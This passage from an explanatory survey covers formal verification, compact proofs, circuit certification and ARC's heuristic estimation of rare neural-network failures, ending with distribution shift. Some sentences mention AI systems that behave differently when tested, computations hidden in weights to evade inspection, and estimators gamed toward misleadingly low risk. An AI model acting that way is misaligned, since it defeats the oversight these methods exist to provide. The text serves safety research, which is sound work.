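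The small size of the certified region is a more serious limitation for a certifier. The larger changes tested were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the region contains no other sentence that a user could type. A certificate can still show that a head's behaviour is stable within the region, and in one case the method separated two heads that researchers had given the same label. One passed on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although attacks had failed to find a counterexample in 90.9%. It took about 45 minutes per sample.

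### Compact proofs

Most verifiers use a network's weights and architecture but not the algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing the algorithm makes a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers on Max-of-4, the task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

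There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the model on all of them. This proves the exact accuracy, but no reasonable proof would be longer. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Gross and colleagues wanted a proof that was shorter than checking every input but gave a more informative bound than 0%.

They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest two numbers are 60 and 58, the 60 gets about 12 times the weight of the 58, so the network answers 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

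A compact proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The other is the record of running that calculation on the trained weights. The explanation determines which shortcuts the calculation takes, but the calculation does not assume that the explanation is correct. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation gives the unexplained parts the most damaging values possible, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful.

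The first big shortcut comes from the way attention averages over its inputs. If neither of two smaller numbers would mislead the network on its own, a mixture of them won't either. The proof therefore only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. To get shorter still, the proof can group together all the numbers well below the largest and use the worst effect that any of them could have. These are the results, averaged over the 151 networks, with the operation counts rounded to powers of two:

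| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next one shortens the proof by a factor of only 16 and loosens the bound by another 25 points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this tension between tightness and compactness as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should allow a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. There is some evidence for this among the 151 networks, where the shorter proofs gave better bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

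The correction in the last row fixes the same error that arose when we applied interval arithmetic to f(x). Suppose we need the minimum of g(x, y) + h(y, z) for a proof but only have time to vary two of the variables at once. If we minimise g and h separately, we may use different values of y for each. When g rises from 0 to 10 as y increases and h falls from 10 to 0, the sum is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues average h over z and add that average to g before minimising, so that both parts use the same y. They then only have to bound the variation of h with z separately. This doubled the certified accuracy for almost no extra work.

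A compact proof derives the ε in the α + ε argument from the weights, without sampling or a confidence level. Most other work on explanations lacks this premise. But the accuracy is an average over equally likely inputs. The method extends to any other distribution that can be written down, but nobody can write down the distribution of messages that people send to a chatbot.

### Structureless noise

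Gross and colleagues could not make the proofs much shorter without losing the bound altogether, and the reason is probably their most important finding. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). The strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, and it corresponds to the size of the number being attended to. A proof that keeps this pattern and bounds the rest of the product loosens the overall bound fairly little.

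The proof could use less computation by keeping the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the four small remainders, instead of multiplying the matrices in full. But it would have to allow for the remainders combining in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy was trivial.

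They call this leftover part structureless noise, because it has no pattern that would explain why its effects mostly cancel. Imagine 100 errors, each either +1 or −1, with unrelated signs. Their total is typically about +10 or −10, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total as large as 100. This gap gets much worse if the errors also pass through further layers that can magnify them.

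More careful research may find structure in some of this noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is none, and that no short human-readable reason exists for why the errors don't build up. In that case, the only proof that the errors cancel would be a calculation with all the weights, and an explanation wouldn't help to shorten it. They therefore suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case, though this gives up the proof.

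### From Max-of-4 to language models

The Max-of-4 networks had no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed the MLP in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that each neuron behaves like a rectangle under a curve. Adding the neurons together approximates the area under the curve (an integral), which gives the score for each possible answer.

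They then bounded the error of this approximation without running the network on every pair of numbers. The bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the true errors were only 3–5%. The gap again came from cancellation. Where the rectangles cover too much of the curve in one place and too little next to it, the errors partly offset each other, but the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the MLP, but it falls well short of proving that the network adds correctly.

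Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on accuracy. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, and there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. The verifier uses the weights and a written explanation that labels each neuron to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the other scores in that network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this distance, the real network must also be right. This is the same argument as for the temperature network's safety margin.

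Because the task is symmetric, a single run is enough to check the idealised network. The whole procedure took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair. It certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but gave a bound of 0% for about half of the 100, even though those networks were just as accurate. Many of them differed from the explanation in ways that the researchers could identify afterwards.

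An older explanation of the same task got 0% for every network. Earlier experiments that swapped activations had not exposed its weakness. When Wu and colleagues ran them on a network for which that explanation could not be right, the results still supported it. A proof is a much harder test to pass by accident. However, they warn against treating a failed proof as a refutation, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof may guarantee less than it could.

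Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the process using a crosscoder, which is a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in this layer

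Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The new error arises partly because several features affect the same neuron at once, while the proof handles them one at a time.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were somewhat informative for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model, meaning that they allowed any performance at all. When the crosscoder was trained to reduce interactions between features, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 60% of the MLP's performance, up from 10%. But even this figure is a measured average, not a proven bound. As of June 2026, a general recipe for turning explanations into proofs exists, but it doesn't yet give a useful guarantee about even a very small language model.

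### Circuits that provably match

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the network it came from, rather than proving accuracy. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input, so that an ordinary verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. Their algorithm starts with the full network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove agreement.

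The regions are small. For each circuit, they chose three test images of the same kind, such as three pictures of the digit 7, and allowed every pixel to change slightly. The theorem is that, for every image in these three regions, the circuit's score for the correct class is within a stated tolerance of the network's. They compared the results with circuits found by the usual method, which checked agreement only on the three images themselves:

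| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits passed, by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. The ordinary circuits' low pass rates are strong evidence that agreement on a few inputs is a poor predictor of agreement on even the inputs closest to them.

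For handwritten digits, raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 enlarged the average proven circuit from 16 neurons to 29 out of 31, so it was hardly simpler than the network. A circuit whose score for "7" is always close to the network's could still give "1" a higher score, because the main theorem doesn't cover the other scores. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten scores to match within a wider tolerance, the average circuit had 28 neurons.

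A second guarantee covers every set of values that the rest of the network can produce across a stated region, while the input to the circuit stays fixed. This makes the choice of ablation much less arbitrary. Only 33–63% of the circuits found by ablating with zeros or averages satisfied this guarantee.

These guarantees don't yet reduce the computation needed to prove properties of the network. To prove that the circuit agrees with the network, the verifier has to process the whole network together with the circuit. A verifier that can do this can usually check an output property on the network directly. The proven circuit is more useful to someone who wants to understand the network and be sure that the explanation holds throughout the region.

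### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with much larger models, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (three billion). It builds a surrogate for each block of a transformer and records in a certificate how closely the surrogate matched the original. Anyone with the files can check that they haven't been altered and rerun the measurements.

In the experiments, however, the surrogates are copies of the original blocks, with the same structure and exactly the same weights. The only errors come from numerical differences between two pieces of software, so it is unsurprising that a TinyLlama built from surrogates predicted text as well as the original. The certificates also cover only the prompts tested, as Andric plainly states. The main set for TinyLlama had four prompts totalling 90 tokens, and a harder set had ten prompts totalling 251.

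BlockCert does include a real proof, which a computer checked in the Lean proof language. It says that if every surrogate is within a known error of its block on all inputs, and no block can magnify differences by more than a known factor, then the error of the whole model has a certain limit:

total error ≤ sum over blocks of (error in the block × the magnification factors of all later blocks)

The theorem is correct, but its conditions aren't established for TinyLlama. The errors are measurements on those few prompts. The magnification factors are partly calculated, and they range from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks listed. If all 22 blocks had a factor of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 10¹⁰⁸, whereas the largest error Andric observed was 2.13. Composing worst-case bounds across blocks therefore gives no useful guarantee here, even when the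 "explanation" is a copy of the network.

BlockCert's record-keeping is still useful, because a certificate that names the exact model, prompts and software, and that outsiders can rerun, is better than a claim in a paper. But it certifies only a set of measurements, and the word "certified" in the title could easily suggest more.

### Using the explanation in place of the network

A developer can avoid the disagreement problem by discarding the network and deploying the simple description instead. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained networks to play simple games, then trained decision trees to imitate them. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and a computer can check every path through it. When training the trees, the researchers gave more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm.

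They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong, and that another is stable at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trees also performed as well as the original networks. The proofs don't depend on how faithfully a tree imitates its network, because the network helped find a good tree but is no longer in use.

The drawbacks of using a tree depend on the task. These trees were given a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so they didn't have to find the ball in an image. A system that uses a camera would need another network to do that, and the proof about the tree doesn't cover that network's mistakes. Nobody has a tree that could replace a general-purpose language model, and the same is true of Rudin's readable models.

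Later researchers tried to keep more of the network's ability. In 2019, He Zhu and colleagues extracted a simple program from a network that controls a machine, verified the program, and used it as a shield. The network controls the machine while its actions keep the machine within a region from which the program can provably keep it safe. If an action would take the machine out of that region, the program takes over. Because only the program has to be verified, the network can be as complicated as its developer likes.

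A shield needs a safe fallback and a rule for when to use it. For a cart balancing a pole, both can be written as equations. For a chatbot, refusing to answer is an obvious fallback, but deciding when an answer would be harmful is most of the original problem.

### What the proof has to be about

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the general case for proof as a basis for AI safety. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

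A proof covers cases that nobody tried, which matters most for rare catastrophes and for systems that might behave differently when tested. A proof can also be easier to check than to find, so an untrusted AI could write it and a small trusted program could check it. The proof can be about something the network produces instead of its weights, such as a controller it designs for a power grid.

Proving that a network won't cause harm in the wider world is difficult mainly because the proof needs an exact specification of harm. "Output the largest of four numbers" and "keep two aircraft at least a given distance apart" have exact definitions, but "don't help anyone to hurt people" does not. An explanation of how a toxin works might help a doctor or a poisoner, and whether it leads to harm depends on facts about the reader that are not in the text. A developer could train a second network to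 recognise harm and use its classifications as the specification, but then the proof would show only that the second network classifies the system's behaviour as harmless, which it may do mistakenly.

Narrower specifications that set conservative limits can prevent some harms without defining harm in general. For example, a developer could prove that an AI agent never sends data outside an approved list of addresses, or that a program the agent writes never reads memory it shouldn't. These limits don't prevent harms that stay within them, such as bad advice sent to an approved address.

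The world model can fail as well. If a proof about a driverless car assumes that pedestrians never run, it doesn't cover a child who chases a ball into the road. The guarantee holds in the street only if the model allows for everything that can happen there, just as the bounds on f(x) had to include every value of f(x). Anyone can check the bounds in the two-neuron example by calculation, but checking the model of a street takes observation and judgement, so a proof about the car can be no more certain than the evidence for the model.

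## Estimating behaviour without a proof

The proofs about Max-of-4 networks gave weak bounds when they had to allow for small errors combining in the most damaging way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Jacob Hilton works, thinks this problem makes proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. ARC's June 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the obvious estimate is that one in ten digits of π is a zero, because no known pattern favours any digit, but a proof would have to rule out every such pattern.

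ARC therefore looks for heuristic estimates, which are predictions of a network's average behaviour calculated from the structure people have found so far. They rest on the assumption that there is no further structure, and they change if someone finds some. In the earlier example of 100 errors of +1 or −1, the heuristic estimate is the total that is typical when the signs are unrelated, about 10 in either direction, instead of the worst case of 100. If someone later shows that the signs tend to match, the estimate goes up.

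### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the rule behind such estimates in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When nothing is known about how two events are related, the estimated probability that both happen is the product of their individual probabilities.

Suppose someone tosses three coins. Event A is a head on coin 1 or coin 2 (or both), and event B is a head on coin 2 or coin 3 (or both). Each has a probability of 3/4. If they are independent, the chance that exactly one of them happens is

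3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5%

The right answer is 25%. The two events share coin 2, and both happen if it lands heads. Exactly one happens only if coin 2 lands tails and the other two coins differ, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2. Once someone points out the shared coin, an estimator can treat heads and tails on coin 2 as separate cases and presume independence within each, which here gives exactly 25%.

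Christiano and colleagues show the same effect in a small logic circuit with three inputs. Treating all its gates as independent gives a 47% chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is again 25%. Neural networks have many such dependencies because many later neurons take input from the same earlier ones.

### Surprise accounting

An estimator needs some way to tell whether people have found enough structure. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how unlikely a behaviour still seems after an explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The total is

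surprise built into the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

The first term counts everything the explanation takes as given. Without this term, a list of all the network's outputs would be a perfect explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves, which a final gate joins, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The post improves the explanation in stages:

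| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates across 15 pairs of connections in the two halves takes 15 bits. This pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%. The resulting drop in surprise roughly offsets the 15 bits, so the total hardly changes.

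The last step is to notice that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. These seven pairs, together with the pattern of NOT gates, make one half the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one is also a proof.

A certifier would start with less information, perhaps only that a model passed a million random tests. They could look for the explanation that makes this result least surprising overall, then check what it implies about other inputs. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably still find the 23-bit explanation, which covers all 256 inputs. But this method can fail, as it does for the earlier network that follows a simple rule except on one password. It would select the rule alone as the explanation for any test results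 that anyone is likely to get.

ARC has also applied its approach to the Max-of-K task, which includes Max-of-4. Its estimate roughly follows the proof that considers at most three different numbers, but approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds are. However, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy, which a proven lower bound cannot.

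### Rare outputs in small transformers

Such estimates would be most useful for behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a small transformer would output a particular token next. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

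Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a new way of choosing inputs makes every failing input 10,000 times more likely, and one sample in 100 now fails. The failure rate under the original distribution is then 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations of tokens that jointly produce the output.

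The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's final internal state on each sample, splits it into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

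Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. These are the average scores:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
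| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its score of 1.48 on the largest model is still what an estimate would get if it were nearly four times too low or about 11 times too high. The scores also make all the methods look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because the researchers adjusted the estimates before scoring each token, using a curve fitted to the known probabilities of the other tokens. Those probabilities would not be available for a behaviour too rare to measure.

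Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more samples, but only up to a point, and it never performed as well as importance sampling. The method assumes that the two parts of the internal state are independent, which isn't really true, and more samples don't remove the error this causes. In ordinary sampling, the error keeps shrinking as the sample grows.

Still, searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that any given input will produce it. A language model could similarly have a failure that nobody can trigger on purpose but whose probability someone could estimate. However, Wu and Hilton's experiments cover only inputs whose tokens are chosen independently and behaviours that consist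 of a single token, while the failures that worry people usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any network design, some estimator that reasons from the network's structure is at least as accurate on average as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator may use advice about the network's structure, which could be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read, because a program uses it, not a person. ARC's explanations therefore don't have to be high-level.

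The hoped-for gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. But this works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

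ARC calls its estimators "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the word. The main rule is that an estimator must never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), and the known structure suggests an average output of zero. Someone runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would still assume an average of zero for the untested inputs, so its estimate would be about 0.0001. If the network in fact always outputs 1, this estimate is off by almost 1 until someone supplies the structure that explains the constant output. The rule protects against a network that behaves well only on the tested inputs, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the advice the estimator is given.

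The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a particular network's average output over bell-curve inputs from its weights, without running the network. For example, if the total input to a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives an average of about 0.40 after negative values are set to zero. The method applies such calculations one layer at a time, tracking averages, how values vary together, and more complicated statistics that describe departures from a bell curve.

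On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the advantage over sampling eventually grows with the network's width, but the proof covers smoother activation functions than those in the main experiments.

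They also tested the method on rare events, using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and the method beat every alternative for probabilities down to roughly one in 50 million. This is probably the best evidence so far that reasoning from weights can reveal rare behaviour that tests using the same amount of computation would miss.

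But all these networks had fewer than a million weights and were untrained. In a small experiment, the researchers used their estimates to train a network with layers of eight neurons to imitate one with layers of 16. The training worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random networks. ARC has since launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

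### AlgZoo

Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny ones with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in ARC's *AlgZoo*. The most studied ones read a sequence of numbers and have to pick out the position of the second-largest. ARC's progress on three of them shows how quickly the difficulty grows:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | What ARC has achieved |
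|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full understanding, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, and an estimate about as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, and no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and worked out what the network does in each. It makes mistakes only in a narrow band where the two numbers are almost equal. The size of this band gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. More than half of these come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048, a match that probably required selection during training. By ARC's standard, an explanation is complete when its surprise is no greater than the amount of selection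 that produced the network, and here the two are plausibly equal.

Checking every region doesn't work for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others store the largest excluding some other number. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining neurons in the original network have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't account for the errors in their approximate descriptions. They can't work out how often the network is right from understanding only part of it.

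By contrast, a computer could run 10,000 random tests almost instantly, and they would measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult to reach for models with only dozens to hundreds of parameters.

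ARC's planned method has to find structure during training, turn it into advice, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe on realistic inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as resting on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which Christiano considers less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

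### Trust from a track record

Suppose the programme succeeds and an estimator puts a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a billion per use. This figure would be an average over a stated distribution of inputs, not a worst-case bound. It would also have no confidence level. Christiano and colleagues write that heuristic estimates don't have to be calibrated, so events given a 1% chance may not happen 1% of the time. A certifier would need some other reason to believe the number.

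One reason to trust an estimate without a proof could be that the estimator has been right before. People could run it on many networks, measure the true failure rates by brute force, and publish how far off it was. This would be quite persuasive for failures that are slightly too rare for routine testing, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. But it can't directly check the estimates that matter most. Measuring a rate of one in a trillion takes trillions of runs, and an estimator that works at one in a million may not work for failures that rare.

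Estimates of this kind have a longer record in mathematics, where they have been both right and wrong. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The presumption of independence suggests that there are infinitely many solutions but that they are very rare, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The same reasoning gives a probability of 100% that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. In fact it has none, because of a relationship between solutions that mathematicians found centuries ago but which is far from obvious. Before they found it, they could not have told from the two calculations alone which one to trust.

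A track record also limits how small a risk anyone can certify. Suppose an estimator comes within a factor of ten of the truth on each of 300 independently chosen networks. By the rule of three, it could still be off by more than that on up to 1% of similar networks. If it then estimates a new network's failure rate at 10⁻¹⁸, the possible 1% chance that the estimate is badly wrong matters far more than the 10⁻¹⁸. Many such errors might be harmless, but the track record doesn't show how many.

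Choosing models by their estimates makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate models each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the estimator is right about 999 of them but gives the last one a failure rate of one in a million. A developer who picks the model with the lowest estimate will pick the one the estimator got wrong. ARC plans to go further by training models to lower the estimate, which could have the same effect on a much larger scale. The estimator would therefore need a record of accuracy on networks whose training favoured misleadingly low estimates, not just on ordinary ones.

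### Trust from an argument

Certifiers might instead trust an estimator because an argument shows it must be accurate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, but it concerns the average error over networks with random weights. Trained networks are very different from random ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to any network a company would deploy.

A more general argument would start from the standards that a good estimator should meet. Christiano and colleagues list six. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. When they wrote, they knew of no estimator that met all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another standard, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its reasoning implies that its estimates are usually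 half the true value, it should already have doubled them. These requirements are sensible, but an estimator could meet all of them and still be wrong because nobody has pointed out the equivalent of coin 2.

Adding more arguments doesn't reliably make an estimate more accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is zero. A valid proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. This happens by chance even when everyone is honest. A developer who wanted a low estimate could search for valid arguments that lower it and leave out the rest.

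ARC proposes collecting the advice automatically while the network trains, so that it records structure as training creates it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide a computation in this way, studying the network after training might never reveal it.

ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice, because some facts about how training selected a network have no short proof. An outside certifier who receives only the finished weights and the advice would therefore have to trust whoever produced the advice. To avoid this, the certifier would have to observe the training or repeat it along with the search for explanations. ARC hopes the search will take no more than about as much compute as the training.

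## Predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tested

ARC's estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs, and a test result applies to inputs like those in the test. Users also send other inputs, such as questions with typos, in other languages, or about events that happened after the developer ran the tests. This difference between test inputs and real ones is called distribution shift.

Explanations could predict behaviour on untested inputs better than test scores do, because someone who knows how a network works can reason about inputs that nobody has tried. But researchers usually find and check an explanation on one set of inputs, and it may be wrong about others.

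### A mechanism that no test uses

Suppose the toy network that compares two temperature readings had a second neuron:

output = a + 0.98 × max(0, b − a) − 5 × max(0, b − 12)

In tests with readings between 0 and 10, the new neuron always outputs zero:

```
            +--> a, passed straight through       [used in tests] --+
readings ---+--> neuron 1: how far b exceeds a    [used in tests] --+--> output
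            +--> neuron 2: how far b exceeds 12   [idle in tests] --+
```

The description "reports the higher reading" fits this network as well as before, until someone enters readings of 3 and 14. Neuron 1 then outputs 11 and neuron 2 outputs 2, so the network outputs 3 + 10.78 − 10 = 3.78 instead of the higher reading, 14.

Methods that rely on activations from the tests can't detect this. Ablating neuron 2 changes nothing in the tests, so a search for the smallest working circuit would leave it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. Reading the weights or computing a verifier's bound for readings up to 20 would expose the neuron here, but neither is practical for a large language model.

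### Simplified networks that stopped matching

An explanation can also fail when it describes the right mechanism too coarsely. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which depends on the most recent bracket that is still open. They were always right on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly always on unfamiliar ones, and about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

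An attention head in the second layer finds the open bracket by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. The researchers simplified these lists in two common ways, either keeping only the directions in which the lists varied most or replacing each list with the nearest of a few typical ones. They then put the simplified lists back into the network and compared its predictions with those of the original network.

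With only four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original on nearly every prediction for familiar bracket arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the original network needed for harder sequences.

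A third simplification gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original network well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. This error is more dangerous for a certifier than the opposite one, because it makes the network look more reliable than it is.

The researchers also simplified four-layer models that predict the next character in Java code, one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was simplifying a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated names was then 75% for Java but as low as 61% for another language. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, so some changes in the input do little harm.

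These were small networks, but later work found similar problems with newer methods and larger models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 sparse autoencoder study in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits in three models with up to eight billion parameters. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as keeping track of which object is in which box, then found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list preserved 93% of the model's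 preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

A high score on the original data does not rule this out. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes, they found a single circuit that did well on both, mostly by combining parts of two different mechanisms. They suggest sorting examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits.

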